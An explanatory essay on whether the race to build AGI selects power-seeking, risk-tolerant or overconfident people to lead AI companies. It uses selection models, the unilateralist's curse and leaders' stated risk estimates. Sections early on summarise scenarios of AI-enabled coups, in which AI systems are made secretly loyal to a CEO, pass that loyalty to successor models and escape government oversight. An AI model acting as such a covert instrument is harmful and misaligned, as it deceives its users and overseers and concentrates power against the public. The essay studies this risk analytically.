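# Whether the race to build AGI puts power-seeking, risk-tolerant people in charge of AI companies

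## The companies, their leaders and what a selection effect is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable mental work. A small group of frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable general AI models) is trying to build it. They are racing because each expects a large and lasting advantage from getting there first, and each sees any delay of its own as a risk of losing that advantage.

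Some critics of the race argue that starting an AGI company, winning control of it and keeping it ahead of rivals all favour people who want power, accept large risks and trust only themselves with AGI. If they are right, the race gives control of AGI to roughly the people one would least want to have it. Others reply that the race mostly attracts optimists, or people who joined to stop someone worse from winning. Still others think the leaders' personalities hardly matter, because competition would push almost anyone into the same decisions.

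### Five companies and who runs them

| Year | Company | Founders | Head in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Koray Kavukcuoglu |
| 2015 | OpenAI | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Sam Altman |
| 2021 | Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and others from OpenAI | Dario Amodei |
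| 2023 | xAI (SpaceXAI since July 2026) | Elon Musk, with a team of researchers | Elon Musk |
| 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Ilya Sutskever |

Founders still run four of the five companies. The exception is Google DeepMind, which Hassabis led from its founding, through its sale to Google in 2014, until August 2026. According to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), Hassabis then became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Kavukcuoglu took over the division as senior vice president. Hassabis called AGI "close at hand" and said that stepping back from daily operations would leave more time for AGI's broader development. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the reshuffle followed delayed models and a string of prominent departures.

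Altman was still chief executive of OpenAI at the start of December, when Moore (2026) reported on his appearance at an Amazon Web Services conference in *The rate of change has really been astonishing*. Musk's xAI merged with the rocket maker SpaceX and took the name SpaceXAI five months later, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Musk holds 84% of the votes at SpaceX, according to Parekh's *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap* (2026).

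Safe Superintelligence differs commercially from the other companies. Its founders set out to build AI beyond human ability without the distraction of selling products along the way, and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) notes that it has yet to release a notable model. Gross, its first chief executive, left for Meta in mid-2025. Sutskever then told staff and investors, in a message SSI (2025) posted on its website, "I am now formally CEO".

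The table doesn't show how closely these people are connected. Musk and Sutskever both helped to found OpenAI before starting their own AI companies, and Anthropic's founders came from there too, so four of the five companies trace back to OpenAI. (A later section covers the long dispute over who would control it.) If the heads of all four share a trait, they don't count as four independent cases, because the trait could have been peculiar to the circle that formed around OpenAI in its first years. Five people would also be too few for statistics even if they were unconnected. Most of the usable evidence on personality therefore has to come from founders and executives in general.

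### Why the character of a company's head might matter

Most chief executives can do only limited damage, however bad their character, because they need other people to carry out their orders. The worry is that AGI would remove this need.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It covers the extreme case, in which someone stages a coup with AI's help, and names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to do so. The report does not rank the three overall, but it singles out leaders within AI projects for one route, called secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users or the law while covertly working for one person.

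In rough outline, the report's scenario begins with a chief executive who replaces staff with AI systems that follow orders, then tells those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models design their successors and pass the loyalty on, and at some point an army buys systems descended from them. No engineer has to agree to this, and quite possibly no engineer knows about it. The scenario requires AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025.

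In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that someone who wants to seize a state today needs the help of many people, who have scruples or at least need a justification they can repeat to others. Soldiers in the United States, he said, are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to feel the same. Machines that simply obey would remove that obstacle. Davidson thought that controlling perhaps a tenth of a military's AI systems could be enough, if the other nine tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

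If the consciences of several thousand subordinates no longer restrain a leader, the leader's own character matters much more. *Extreme power concentration*, a long profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, adds that once safeguards set up by others became inconvenient, power-seeking people in authority might just remove them.

Still, Forethought's argument depends less on wicked leaders than one might expect. Executives have ordinary reasons to want AI that obeys them, even if they never think of seizing power. Forethought also suggests that leaders might consider a coup only once they see a clear opportunity. On that view, a fairly normal person in the wrong position is already dangerous, and a bad selection process adds to that danger.

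The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, presents the same idea as a story in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. In July 2027, the CEO of a fictional company called OpenBrain fears that the government is about to take charge of AI. The CEO has private use of a model that refuses no request and keeps no logs, and gets a few compliant employees to hand over the remaining permissions by claiming to be hunting for spies. Copies of the model then retrain the company's AI to serve the CEO in secret. Government oversight arrives a few months later, too late to stop the CEO because the AI systems advising the overseers are already under the CEO's control.

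The group openly states the story's assumptions. Developers must have learned to give AI the goals they intend, while nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. One company must be well ahead of the rest. Its chief executive must be power-hungry and take the chance when it comes. The group's members do not defend this last assumption but "leave it to the reader to determine how dubious this assumption is".

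Their own guesses at the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, given that AI itself does not take over first, range from 2% to 20%. This probability is the product of the chance that some executive gets the opportunity and the chance that this executive would use it. The selection argument is about the executive's willingness to use it. A close race, which is supposed to favour the wrong people, may also make the opportunity less likely, because the scenario requires a commanding lead and close competition makes it harder for any one of them to act alone.

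### Selection, and two explanations that resemble it

A selection effect is a difference between a group and the wider population that comes from how people got into the group rather than what happened to them afterward. For example, professional basketball players are very tall because teams hire tall people, not because playing basketball made them taller.

Basketball also shows two effects that differ from selection. Players are much fitter than the public in large part because they train, and training changes whoever does it. In the last minute of a close game, the losing team fouls on purpose to stop the clock. The rules and the score make this sensible for any team, whether or not it recruited players who like to foul.

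Suppose the chief executive of an AI company hides a safety problem from the board. The race may have put a secretive person in the job, years of deference and flattery may have made an ordinary person secretive, or any executive with a rival three months behind might have done the same. All three cases look the same from outside, but they call for different remedies. Choosing leaders more carefully helps if selection is the cause, but much less if the job corrupts whoever holds it, and hardly at all if competition would push any executive to do it.

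The OpenBrain story contains all three. Its chief executive likes being in control from the start. Fear of losing the company to the government leads the executive to act in August 2027 instead of later. The executive's megalomania grows afterwards, with success and public adoration. Reading the story as a warning about bad founders captures only one part of it.

These explanations make different predictions. If selection explains the difference, it should have been there before the person took the job. If holding office explains it, the same person should score differently before and after. If competition explains it, conduct should stay much the same when the head changes and the pressure does not. Google DeepMind's change of head in August 2026 could in principle test the last prediction, but it is a poor test because Hassabis stays on as chair and Alphabet owned the division before and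 after.

### Entry, control and survival

Selection can act on AI leaders at three stages: entry, control and survival. Entry concerns who starts a frontier AI company. Control concerns who wins command of it over co-founders, boards and investors. Survival concerns who is still in charge when the company is ahead, which requires the leader to keep the job and the company to keep up with its rivals.

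Not everyone passes through every stage. Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind but didn't found it, and Gross helped found Safe Superintelligence but left after about a year. A trait can also help at one stage and hurt at another. For example, boldness may help someone start a company but later alarm its board.

Small advantages compound across the stages, so the argument does not need a strong effect at any one of them. As an invented example, suppose one in twenty of the people who could start a frontier AI company has a strong desire for power, and such people are twice as likely as the rest to get through each of the three stages. The odds then rise from 1 to 19 to 8 to 19, so about 30% of those still leading at the end have the trait, up from 5%. If such people are only 20% more likely to get through each stage, the final share is about 8%. If boards and colleagues resist them, so that the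 trait halves their chances at the control stage but still doubles them at the other two, the share is just under 10%. The result depends on the size and direction of each effect, which can only be learned from evidence.

Entry is the hardest stage to study. Measuring it properly would require comparing founders with people who had the skill and backing to start such a company but chose not to, and those people are hard to trace.

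### Four traits that are easy to confuse

Critics of AI leaders tend to conflate several traits. Desire for power is a lasting wish to control or influence other people, which is different from wanting money, status or achievement. Risk tolerance is a willingness to accept a correctly understood chance of serious loss. Overconfidence is overestimating one's own ability, accuracy or chance of success. Narcissism, in the management research that later sections draw on, means a score on a questionnaire or other scale for grandiosity, entitlement and the need for admiration. Everyone falls somewhere on such a scale, and a high score is not a clinical diagnosis.

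Risk tolerance and overconfidence are the hardest pair of traits to tell apart, because they produce the same behaviour. Suppose two founders are each deciding whether to release a product that has a one in ten chance of ruining the company. The first knows the odds and thinks the prize is worth the risk. The second would never knowingly accept more than a one in a hundred chance of ruin, but has convinced herself that the real figure is one in a thousand. Both release the product. The second founder is timid, has no particular wish for power over others and does not care for applause, so only her overconfidence explains her decision. Better evidence about the odds would change her decision but not the first founder's.

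Desire for power can also occur without the other traits. A long-serving committee secretary, for example, may want to decide who gets what, but judge every vote accurately, never gamble and be happy for others to take the credit. Someone like that might be less likely to seize power than the word "power-seeking" suggests. The AI Futures Project points out that an executive who takes over with the help of secretly loyal AI cannot tell whether the AI is really loyal or is using the executive and will turn on them later. Going ahead may take unreasonable confidence that the AI is loyal. A person who wanted power badly but judged the odds well might hold back, so the scenario seems to require at least two of these traits in the same person.

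The belief that only oneself can be trusted with AGI does not fit neatly into any of the four. It could be overconfidence in one's own judgement, or a respectable-sounding excuse for wanting control. It could also be a fair assessment of the competition, and several founders have given roughly that reason for starting their companies.

### What the evidence has to answer

One question is whether the heads of AI companies are unusual compared with the public or with other people who have similar skills. Another is whether racing for AGI makes them more unusual than founding an ordinary company would. Answering the second question requires comparing them with founders of software or drug companies, who may themselves be far from average.

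It is quite possible that AI leaders want power more than most people do, but only as much as founders in other industries. Critics would then be right that power-seeking people run AI companies but wrong to blame the race, and slowing it would leave the same sort of people in charge.

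## The case that the race favours people who want power

The argument that the race itself favours power-seekers needs a premise for each of the three stages:

1. Entry: people who want control of AGI are likelier than others to start a company that builds it.
2. Control: founders and executives who fight for command of the company are likelier to get it.
3. Survival: leaders who give up advantages for the sake of other values fall behind leaders who don't.

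If all three premises are true, whoever is in charge when a company reaches AGI probably wants power more than most people do, even if nobody planned it that way. The premises describe tendencies, so the character of any one winner would neither prove nor refute the argument.

### What racing adds at each stage

The race attracts entrants with an enormous prize. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes the prize for companies as a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion in annual economic output, which they would capture by automating human labour. Someone who wants money has good reason to pursue this prize, but could also do very well by coming second. Second place is worth much less to someone who wants control, at least if the winner gets a lasting lead.

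*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) recommends treating the people in this race as basically rational actors who believe that winning it amounts to deciding humanity's fate. Such a race should attract people who want to make that decision, as well as people who are afraid of who else might make it.

At the control stage, the race adds a need for capital. By March 2025, Aguirre wrote, the people and money devoted to AI matched a dozen Manhattan Projects and several Apollo programmes. Founders can't fund work on this scale themselves, so they have to raise billions from investors and large technology companies. These backers may want votes or board seats in return, and each round of fundraising can reopen the question of who runs the company. A founder who hates this bargaining may leave it to a co-founder, who then becomes the person the investors know and trust. By contrast,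 a founder whose company grows slowly out of its own sales may never have to fight for control.

At the survival stage, the race also penalises delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) similarly argues that although many employees of AI companies care about safety, competition compels the companies to move faster and seek more influence "lest the company perish".

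Both warnings fit the competition explanation at least as well as the selection one. An official who accepts a 10% risk of disaster under pressure may be quite ordinary. Selection requires that leaders differ in how far they give in to that pressure, and that the race removes those who resist.

The heads of AI companies may differ in how they trade power against other things, such as safety or sharing the benefits of AI, rather than in their ultimate goals. One proposal is to judge them mainly on those trade-offs, because their final goals matter mostly after one of them has won. Until then, a company can nearly always gain some expected power by being a little less cautious, and its leader has to decide each time whether to do so. A leader may sincerely support safety research, and pay for a good deal of it, only as long as the company keeps its position, so the most revealing decisions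 are those where the research would threaten that position.

### Who makes the argument

Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence made a version of the argument under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He expected that, with very few exceptions, the person in charge of AGI would be "very good with the way of power", and he said choosing that person would be a lot like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone "who would be described as a saint" to get the role, but that it was worth trying.

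Few people were better placed to judge than Sutskever, who had worked alongside several of the contenders, had urged OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in 2023, and was running a competing company at the time of the testimony. The same history gives Sutskever reasons to think poorly of whoever came out on top. Asked to justify the claim, Sutskever said only that this is how the world seems to work. The claim is also about skill at handling power, not desire for it. The two probably go together, since people tend to get good at what they keep doing, but a reluctant leader can be a capable politician.

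*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, a personal essay by someone who worked at OpenAI at the time, argues that there had been relatively few fights over AI because most people did not yet see control of it as an important kind of power. As they come to see it that way, it argues, the fights will get bigger and draw in people who are extremely good at winning them. If so, the control stage gets harsher over time, and the people who come through it in 2026 should be more formidable than those who did in 2016.

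Aguirre makes the case more bluntly. In 2026 a jury threw out Musk's lawsuit because it had come too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* quoted Aguirre asking whether anybody really believed that love of humanity was driving any of this. "It's power," he said. In the same article he blamed "the corrupting influence of large piles of money", which is a different explanation, since money can corrupt people who came in with good intentions. He comes closer to a claim about selection in *Keep the Future Human*, which says that every participant in the race believes that intelligence equals power and that it would be the best steward of that power. Aguirre thinks they are wrong about the first part, because AGI would absorb power instead of granting it to its makers. If he is right, the race favours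 people who want power and overrate their chances of keeping it.

The trial prompted Hayden Field, a reporter at the technology site The Verge, to ask why these people control a trillion-dollar industry. In *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people*, Field (2026) found almost nobody in the case worth trusting. But Field's evidence is mainly about candour, and an executive can be evasive out of greed or embarrassment without caring much about power. A trial is also a skewed sample. Each side's lawyers were looking for whatever made the other side look worst, and founders who part on good terms don't end up in court, so their emails stay private.

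Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the business school IMD, draws on research into "dark" traits in chief executives, among them excessive risk-taking, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and abusiveness. According to IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), these traits can help a normal technology company. For instance, willingness to take big risks may persuade investors to back an unproven product, and a narcissist may be good at attracting talent. Watkins considers the same traits a huge problem in AI, which he compares to a weapon of mass destruction, and notes that the US military screens the people it allows near such weapons.

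Watkins includes an illustrative fitness test and says that its first three parts, on poor impulse control, mistrust and lack of empathy, would be enough to eliminate dark personalities. But none of the questions is about wanting power over others, so a patient, trusting and kind person who wanted it could pass. Watkins also doesn't claim that the AGI race produces leaders with dark traits. If those traits already help people in ordinary technology companies, AI companies may simply have drawn their executives from that industry and put them in charge of a more dangerous technology.

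### How much a small advantage can do

Even if wanting power helps someone only slightly in reaching the top, the people who get there might be noticeably more power-seeking than those who don't, because so few make it. A standard statistical formula gives the size of the difference.

Suppose that everyone in some pool of candidates has a success score, which adds up their skill, luck, connections and anything else that helps, and that the fraction *p* with the highest scores become leaders. Suppose also that desire for power and the success score both follow the normal bell curve, and that the correlation between them is *r*. Measured in standard deviations above the average of the pool, the leaders' average desire for power is then:

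average trait of the leaders = *r* × *i*(*p*), where *i*(*p*) = (height of the normal curve at the cutoff) ÷ *p*

The quantity *i*(*p*) is the leaders' average success score. Their desire for power rises with this score only to the extent that the two are correlated, so the formula multiplies *i*(*p*) by *r*.

If one candidate in 10,000 succeeds, the cutoff lies about 3.72 standard deviations above the average, where the curve's height is about 0.000396. Dividing that height by 0.0001, the share who succeed, gives an *i* of about 3.96. A correlation of 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, then puts the average leader 0.40 standard deviations above the pool's average, and a correlation of 0.3 puts the average leader 1.19 above it.

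| Fraction who succeed | *i*(*p*) | Leaders' average if *r* = 0.1 | Leaders' average if *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.75 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.96 | 0.40 | 1.19 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.95 | 0.49 | 1.48 |

The average depends much more on the correlation than on how exclusive the job is. Making the job a hundred times harder to get, from one in 10,000 to one in a million, raises the average by only a quarter, while tripling the correlation triples it. Critics therefore need evidence about the correlation, because pointing out how few people ever run a frontier AI company does little to support their case.

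The leaders would want power more than the candidates do on average, but there would be many exceptions. If one candidate in 10,000 succeeds and the correlation is 0.1, about 35% of the leaders would want power less than the average candidate does. With a correlation of 0.3, about 11% would. About 2.3% of all candidates are more than two standard deviations above the average in their desire for power, but among the leaders the share would be about 5% at the lower correlation and 20% at the higher one. For the risk of a coup, the share of leaders at this extreme probably matters more than the average, because a single leader could attempt one.

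The calculation makes several assumptions that could easily be wrong:

- The relationship may not be a straight line. Moderate ambition might help people rise while extreme ambition frightens off their colleagues. The correlation would still be positive, but the most power-hungry candidates would do badly, and the shares in the previous paragraph would be too high.
- The formula treats the whole climb as one filter. If the same one in 10,000 had to pass three equally strict filters, with separate luck at each, a correlation of 0.1 every time would put the average leader about 0.6 standard deviations above the pool instead of 0.40. If the trait hurt at one of the three stages as much as it helped at each of the others, the figure would be about 0.2.
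- The result is relative to the pool. If the candidates are all people with the skill and backing to start an AI company, they may differ from the public before any filter acts, and far more than one in 10,000 of them may succeed.

Comparing these numbers with published research can also mislead, because the *r* in the formula is the correlation with the underlying success score, which nobody observes. If a study recorded only whether each person became a leader, an *r* of 0.1 and one success in 10,000 would produce a correlation of about 0.004, which most readers would take for no effect.

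### How well the premises hold up

The premise that the race attracts people who want power looks the weakest, at least for the companies founded first. In 2010 or 2015, someone who mainly wanted power had more reliable ways to get it than a research laboratory pursuing a goal that many experts thought was decades away. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* in effect concedes this when it says that people had not yet seen control of AI as an important kind of power, and that advocates of AI safety helped to found three of the leading companies. Field reports that in March 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman and Musk were drafting a letter asking the US government to set up a regulator for AI safety. Altman agreed to soften the letter after Microsoft's chief executive objected, but it is not obvious that people who wanted AGI for themselves would have begun by asking for a regulator.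 The premise is more plausible for people who entered later, once it was obvious how much power AI could bring.

Motives are usually mixed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists money, a positive self-image, desire for power and a wish to see one's own decisions as "the right thing to do" among the interests that might blind AI developers to danger. A founder could have all four motives without knowing which was strongest.

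Even if today's leaders do want control of AGI, they may not have wanted it when they started. In an April 2026 blog post, quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it*, Altman blamed the drama between AI companies on the "totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", which "makes people do crazy things". He added that OpenAI wanted to be a voice and a stakeholder but not to have all the power. This explains the drama by what the prospect of AGI does to people, not by which people the race selects. The explanation is convenient for someone in Altman's position because it spreads the blame across the field. Still, it could be correct, and it would explain why founders who began by fearing concentrated power ended up fighting over it.

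The control premise is much easier to believe, since people who never compete for a post seldom get it. But colleagues can notice ambition and resist it. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* argues that the world has strong defences against anyone who appears to be gathering power, and that these often work regardless of the person's stated motives. Early in OpenAI's history, for example, Musk sought more control of the company and left when the other founders refused, as Axios recounts. By Field's account, he sought that control in the name of keeping OpenAI open. The refusal denied him control of OpenAI but did not take him out of the race, because he could afford to start a competitor. Resistance by co-founders may therefore filter out ambitious people of ordinary means much more effectively than it does billionaires.

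The survival premise seems almost self-evident, as does the related claim that gamblers should beat cautious players when the winner takes everything. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) tested that claim with a mathematical model in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*. In the model, players meet in groups, and each draws a result from a lottery whose type is fixed in advance. The player with the highest result wins, and the next generation copies only the winner's type of lottery.

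In small contests, success depends on how often a player comes out ahead, regardless of the margin. For example, in groups of two, a cautious player who always scores 1 might face a gambler who scores 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1, but the cautious player wins two contests out of three, so the gamblers gradually disappear. If the gambler instead scores 1.5 two thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, the average is still 1, but the gambler wins two contests out of three, so the gamblers take over.

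Larger groups give long-shot gamblers a bigger advantage. One such gambler facing nine cautious players still wins a third of the time, when an equal share would be a tenth. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups the winning type is the one with the best chance of an extremely high result. They found weaker support for the intuition in a single contest among the entire population, which is closer to how people picture the race to AGI. There, the type with the best chance of an extremely high result can still fail to take over.

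The kind of risk therefore matters greatly for AI companies. Releasing an AI system with less testing usually gains some time and occasionally ends in disaster, so it resembles the gamble that wins even between two players. Betting the company on an unproven line of research resembles the long shot, which succeeds as a strategy only when there are many competitors. A race among a handful of companies may therefore favour people who cut corners without favouring bold visionaries. The model does not include desire for power, and someone who doesn't want power could win by cutting corners.

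The same difficulty affects the survival premise. The race penalises leaders who give up advantages, whatever their reasons for wanting to win. A founder who wants to rule and a founder who is desperate to stop someone else from ruling may refuse the same concessions. Survival selects for unwillingness to make concessions, and the control stage selects mostly for skill at getting one's way. Only the entry stage selects directly for the wish to control AGI, and it has the least evidence behind it.

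Wanting control of a company is also different from wanting control of a society. Many founders insist on keeping voting control because they have seen boards dismiss other founders, or because they can't bear to watch somebody else run what they built, and they have no wish to govern anyone outside the company. Sutskever's comparison with politicians helps show the difference, since most politicians in democracies want office very badly and still leave it when they lose. Critics can reply that AGI might turn control of a company into control of a society. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* raises the possibility that a company with a decisive lead could turn economic dominance into political control, which would give political power to a founder who only wanted to keep the company. On that argument, the founder's position is dangerous whether or not the founder wanted power over society.

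Testing the heads of the five companies for desire for power would settle little, even if the test were perfect. The average score of any five people picked at random from the pool would typically miss the pool's average by about 0.45 standard deviations, which is more than the 0.40 shift that the selection formula gives for a correlation of 0.1 when one candidate in 10,000 succeeds. Reliably detecting a shift of 0.40 would take about fifty unrelated leaders, and detecting the larger shift of 1.19 would take about six. Without such a test, critics mostly infer that these people want power from the fact that they have it and have fought over it, which is what the argument was supposed to explain.

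## The case that the race favours optimists, not power-seekers

The power-seeking argument has the least evidence on who enters the race. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a different trait decides this. They argue in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that the founders were people who had convinced themselves that it would all be fine.

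Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would kill everyone, including the people who built it. They therefore have to explain why anyone is trying to build it. A desire for power isn't enough of an explanation, because a founder who wants to rule must also expect to survive, and given the danger they describe, that expectation is optimistic.

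### Who started the companies

Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015, people who said in earnest that superintelligence would destroy the world got puzzled looks and little sympathy. Some people suspected that aligning it (getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend) would be hard in the way that launching rockets is hard. "None of them founded OpenAI," they write. They say that nearly all of the people now running the leading companies had seen the arguments, and that they themselves spoke to many of these people beforehand.

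Yudkowsky and Soares describe what happened next as ordinary. The head of a bold new company tends to overestimate its chances, because people who judge the odds soberly are less likely to try. (A later section covers research on founders' confidence, which bears on how general this is.) They say outright that the people in charge of AI are not especially reckless, but failure in AI would be much worse than in other businesses. Someone who opens a restaurant on a hopeless corner may have made the same kind of mistake, but loses only their savings.

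The supplement's qualification is about the people running the companies, whom it judges by what is normal for founders, and it doesn't defend how the companies behave. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another part of the supplement, calls even the more cautious AI companies reckless. It also doubts that carelessness will make such companies fail, since Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years and is still a huge company.

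They accept that money and power motivate some people. An engineer may reason that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so turning down a huge salary achieves nothing, and a few may hope to rule the world if their company wins. But they doubt that these motives are the biggest factor at most of the companies, and they point to inventors who were harmed by their own mistakes. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded.

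One weakness of the account is that its main evidence is what two committed opponents of the companies remember of private conversations. Another is that it can become circular. Altman looks like a counterexample, because shortly before co-founding OpenAI he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". But if the account treats starting a company as proof that a person never took the danger seriously, no founder could count as a counterexample.

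### The unilateralist's curse

Optimists can end up in charge even if people in general have no bias towards optimism. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody. Each actor wants what is best for all, estimates the step's value, and acts if the estimate is positive. The actor with the highest estimate then decides for the whole group, and is the most likely to have overestimated the benefit.

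One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't, and the rabbits became the country's most reviled pests because one person thought them harmless.

Suppose that *N* actors are considering a harmful project, and that each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it to be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

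*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each actor's error independently follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly judges the project worthwhile only if the error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. In a group of ten, all the actors correctly reject the project only about 18% of the time, so at least one goes ahead 82% of the time. In a group of five, at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. Those who go ahead believe on average that the project is worth about +0.5, so they overrate it by about 1.5, even though the group as a whole has no bias.

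Other ways of deciding give very different results. The last column of the table shows the case where half the variance in each actor's error is common to all ten, as might happen if they had read the same papers and worked in the same places.

| How the ten decide on a project worth −1 | Goes ahead if errors are independent | Goes ahead if errors are half shared |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on their own estimate | 82% | 54% |
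| One of them, picked in advance, decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| They average their estimates | 0.08% | 9% |
| At least six must vote in favour | 0.2% | 8% |

Averaging works because independent errors mostly cancel out. The average of ten estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.32, so it would have to be wrong by more than three standard deviations to make this project look good. Voting does nearly as well, and it doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Bostrom and colleagues describe this kind of deference as "comply in action, defy in thought". With independent errors, a six-vote rule would still approve a good project, worth +1, about 99% of the time.

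Actors who can't communicate can protect the group by setting a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates of a project's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if projects are as likely to be good as bad, and their values vary as widely as the errors in the estimates, each of two actors should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1. With four actors and a project worth −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that at least one of them mistakenly goes ahead from about 50% to 9%.

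The curse favours the optimism account over the power account at the entry stage. Desire for power may make someone a little more likely to start a company, but in this model a person's estimate of the project alone determines whether they start one, so selection for high estimates is strong. Optimism and desire for power can also work together. If each of the ten people would privately gain half a unit from going ahead, in money, fame or power, each needs only an estimate above −0.5 to act, and the chance that at least one of them acts rises from 82% to 97.5%.

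AI founders fit the model imperfectly. The model assumes that the project has the same value whoever carries it out, but several founders started companies believing that AGI would be safer in their hands. Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, because many of them were once at OpenAI. As the last column shows, correlated errors make a reckless entrant less likely but pooled judgement much less reliable, because people who share a mistake will confirm it to one another.

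A vote among the existing companies would also be biased, because people who could have built AGI but judged it a bad idea never acquired the staff and computers, and so would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that the vote might have to include everyone the project affects.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history isn't obviously on their side, because much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its criticism on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries were probably too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of defiance. Past successes by mavericks are also poor guidance for a project whose failure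 might leave no survivors.

### Misjudging a risk and accepting it

Optimists and risk-takers behave alike, so telling them apart requires knowing how large a risk each leader perceives. Several leaders of AI companies have published estimates of that risk, which most founders in other industries never do.

Amodei's estimate has the longest record. He told Fortune (2023) that the risk of AI going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". In September 2025, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He reaffirmed a 10–25% chance that civilisation collapses, according to the summary published with *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an Emily Chang interview posted that June. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, still gave that range in September.

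Other figures come from the supplement, from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and from TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026):

| Who | Stated chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | 10–20% | "Doom" |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
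| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Very low", no number | AI wiping out humanity |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Much lower than for a nuclear holocaust | "Doom" |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 10–20% | Extinction |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" |

These people are not all estimating the same event, so small differences mean little. Still, if the race selected strongly for optimists, the heads of AI companies should give clearly lower figures than equally well-informed people who don't run one. Altman and LeCun do, but Musk and Amodei give about the same figures as Hinton, who helped found the field and has no company to defend.

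Such candour counts against the simplest optimism account, in which founders think AI is safe. Someone who sincerely believes in a 10% risk of catastrophe, and thinks their own work adds to it, is knowingly accepting a large risk. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with bridge engineers, who aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on resigning in September 2026 that the industry understands the risks and is going ahead anyway.

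A remark Musk made in July 2025 supports the same conclusion. He said AI would most likely be good, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the alternative and would at least like to be alive to see it. If he meant that literally, better evidence might not change his mind.

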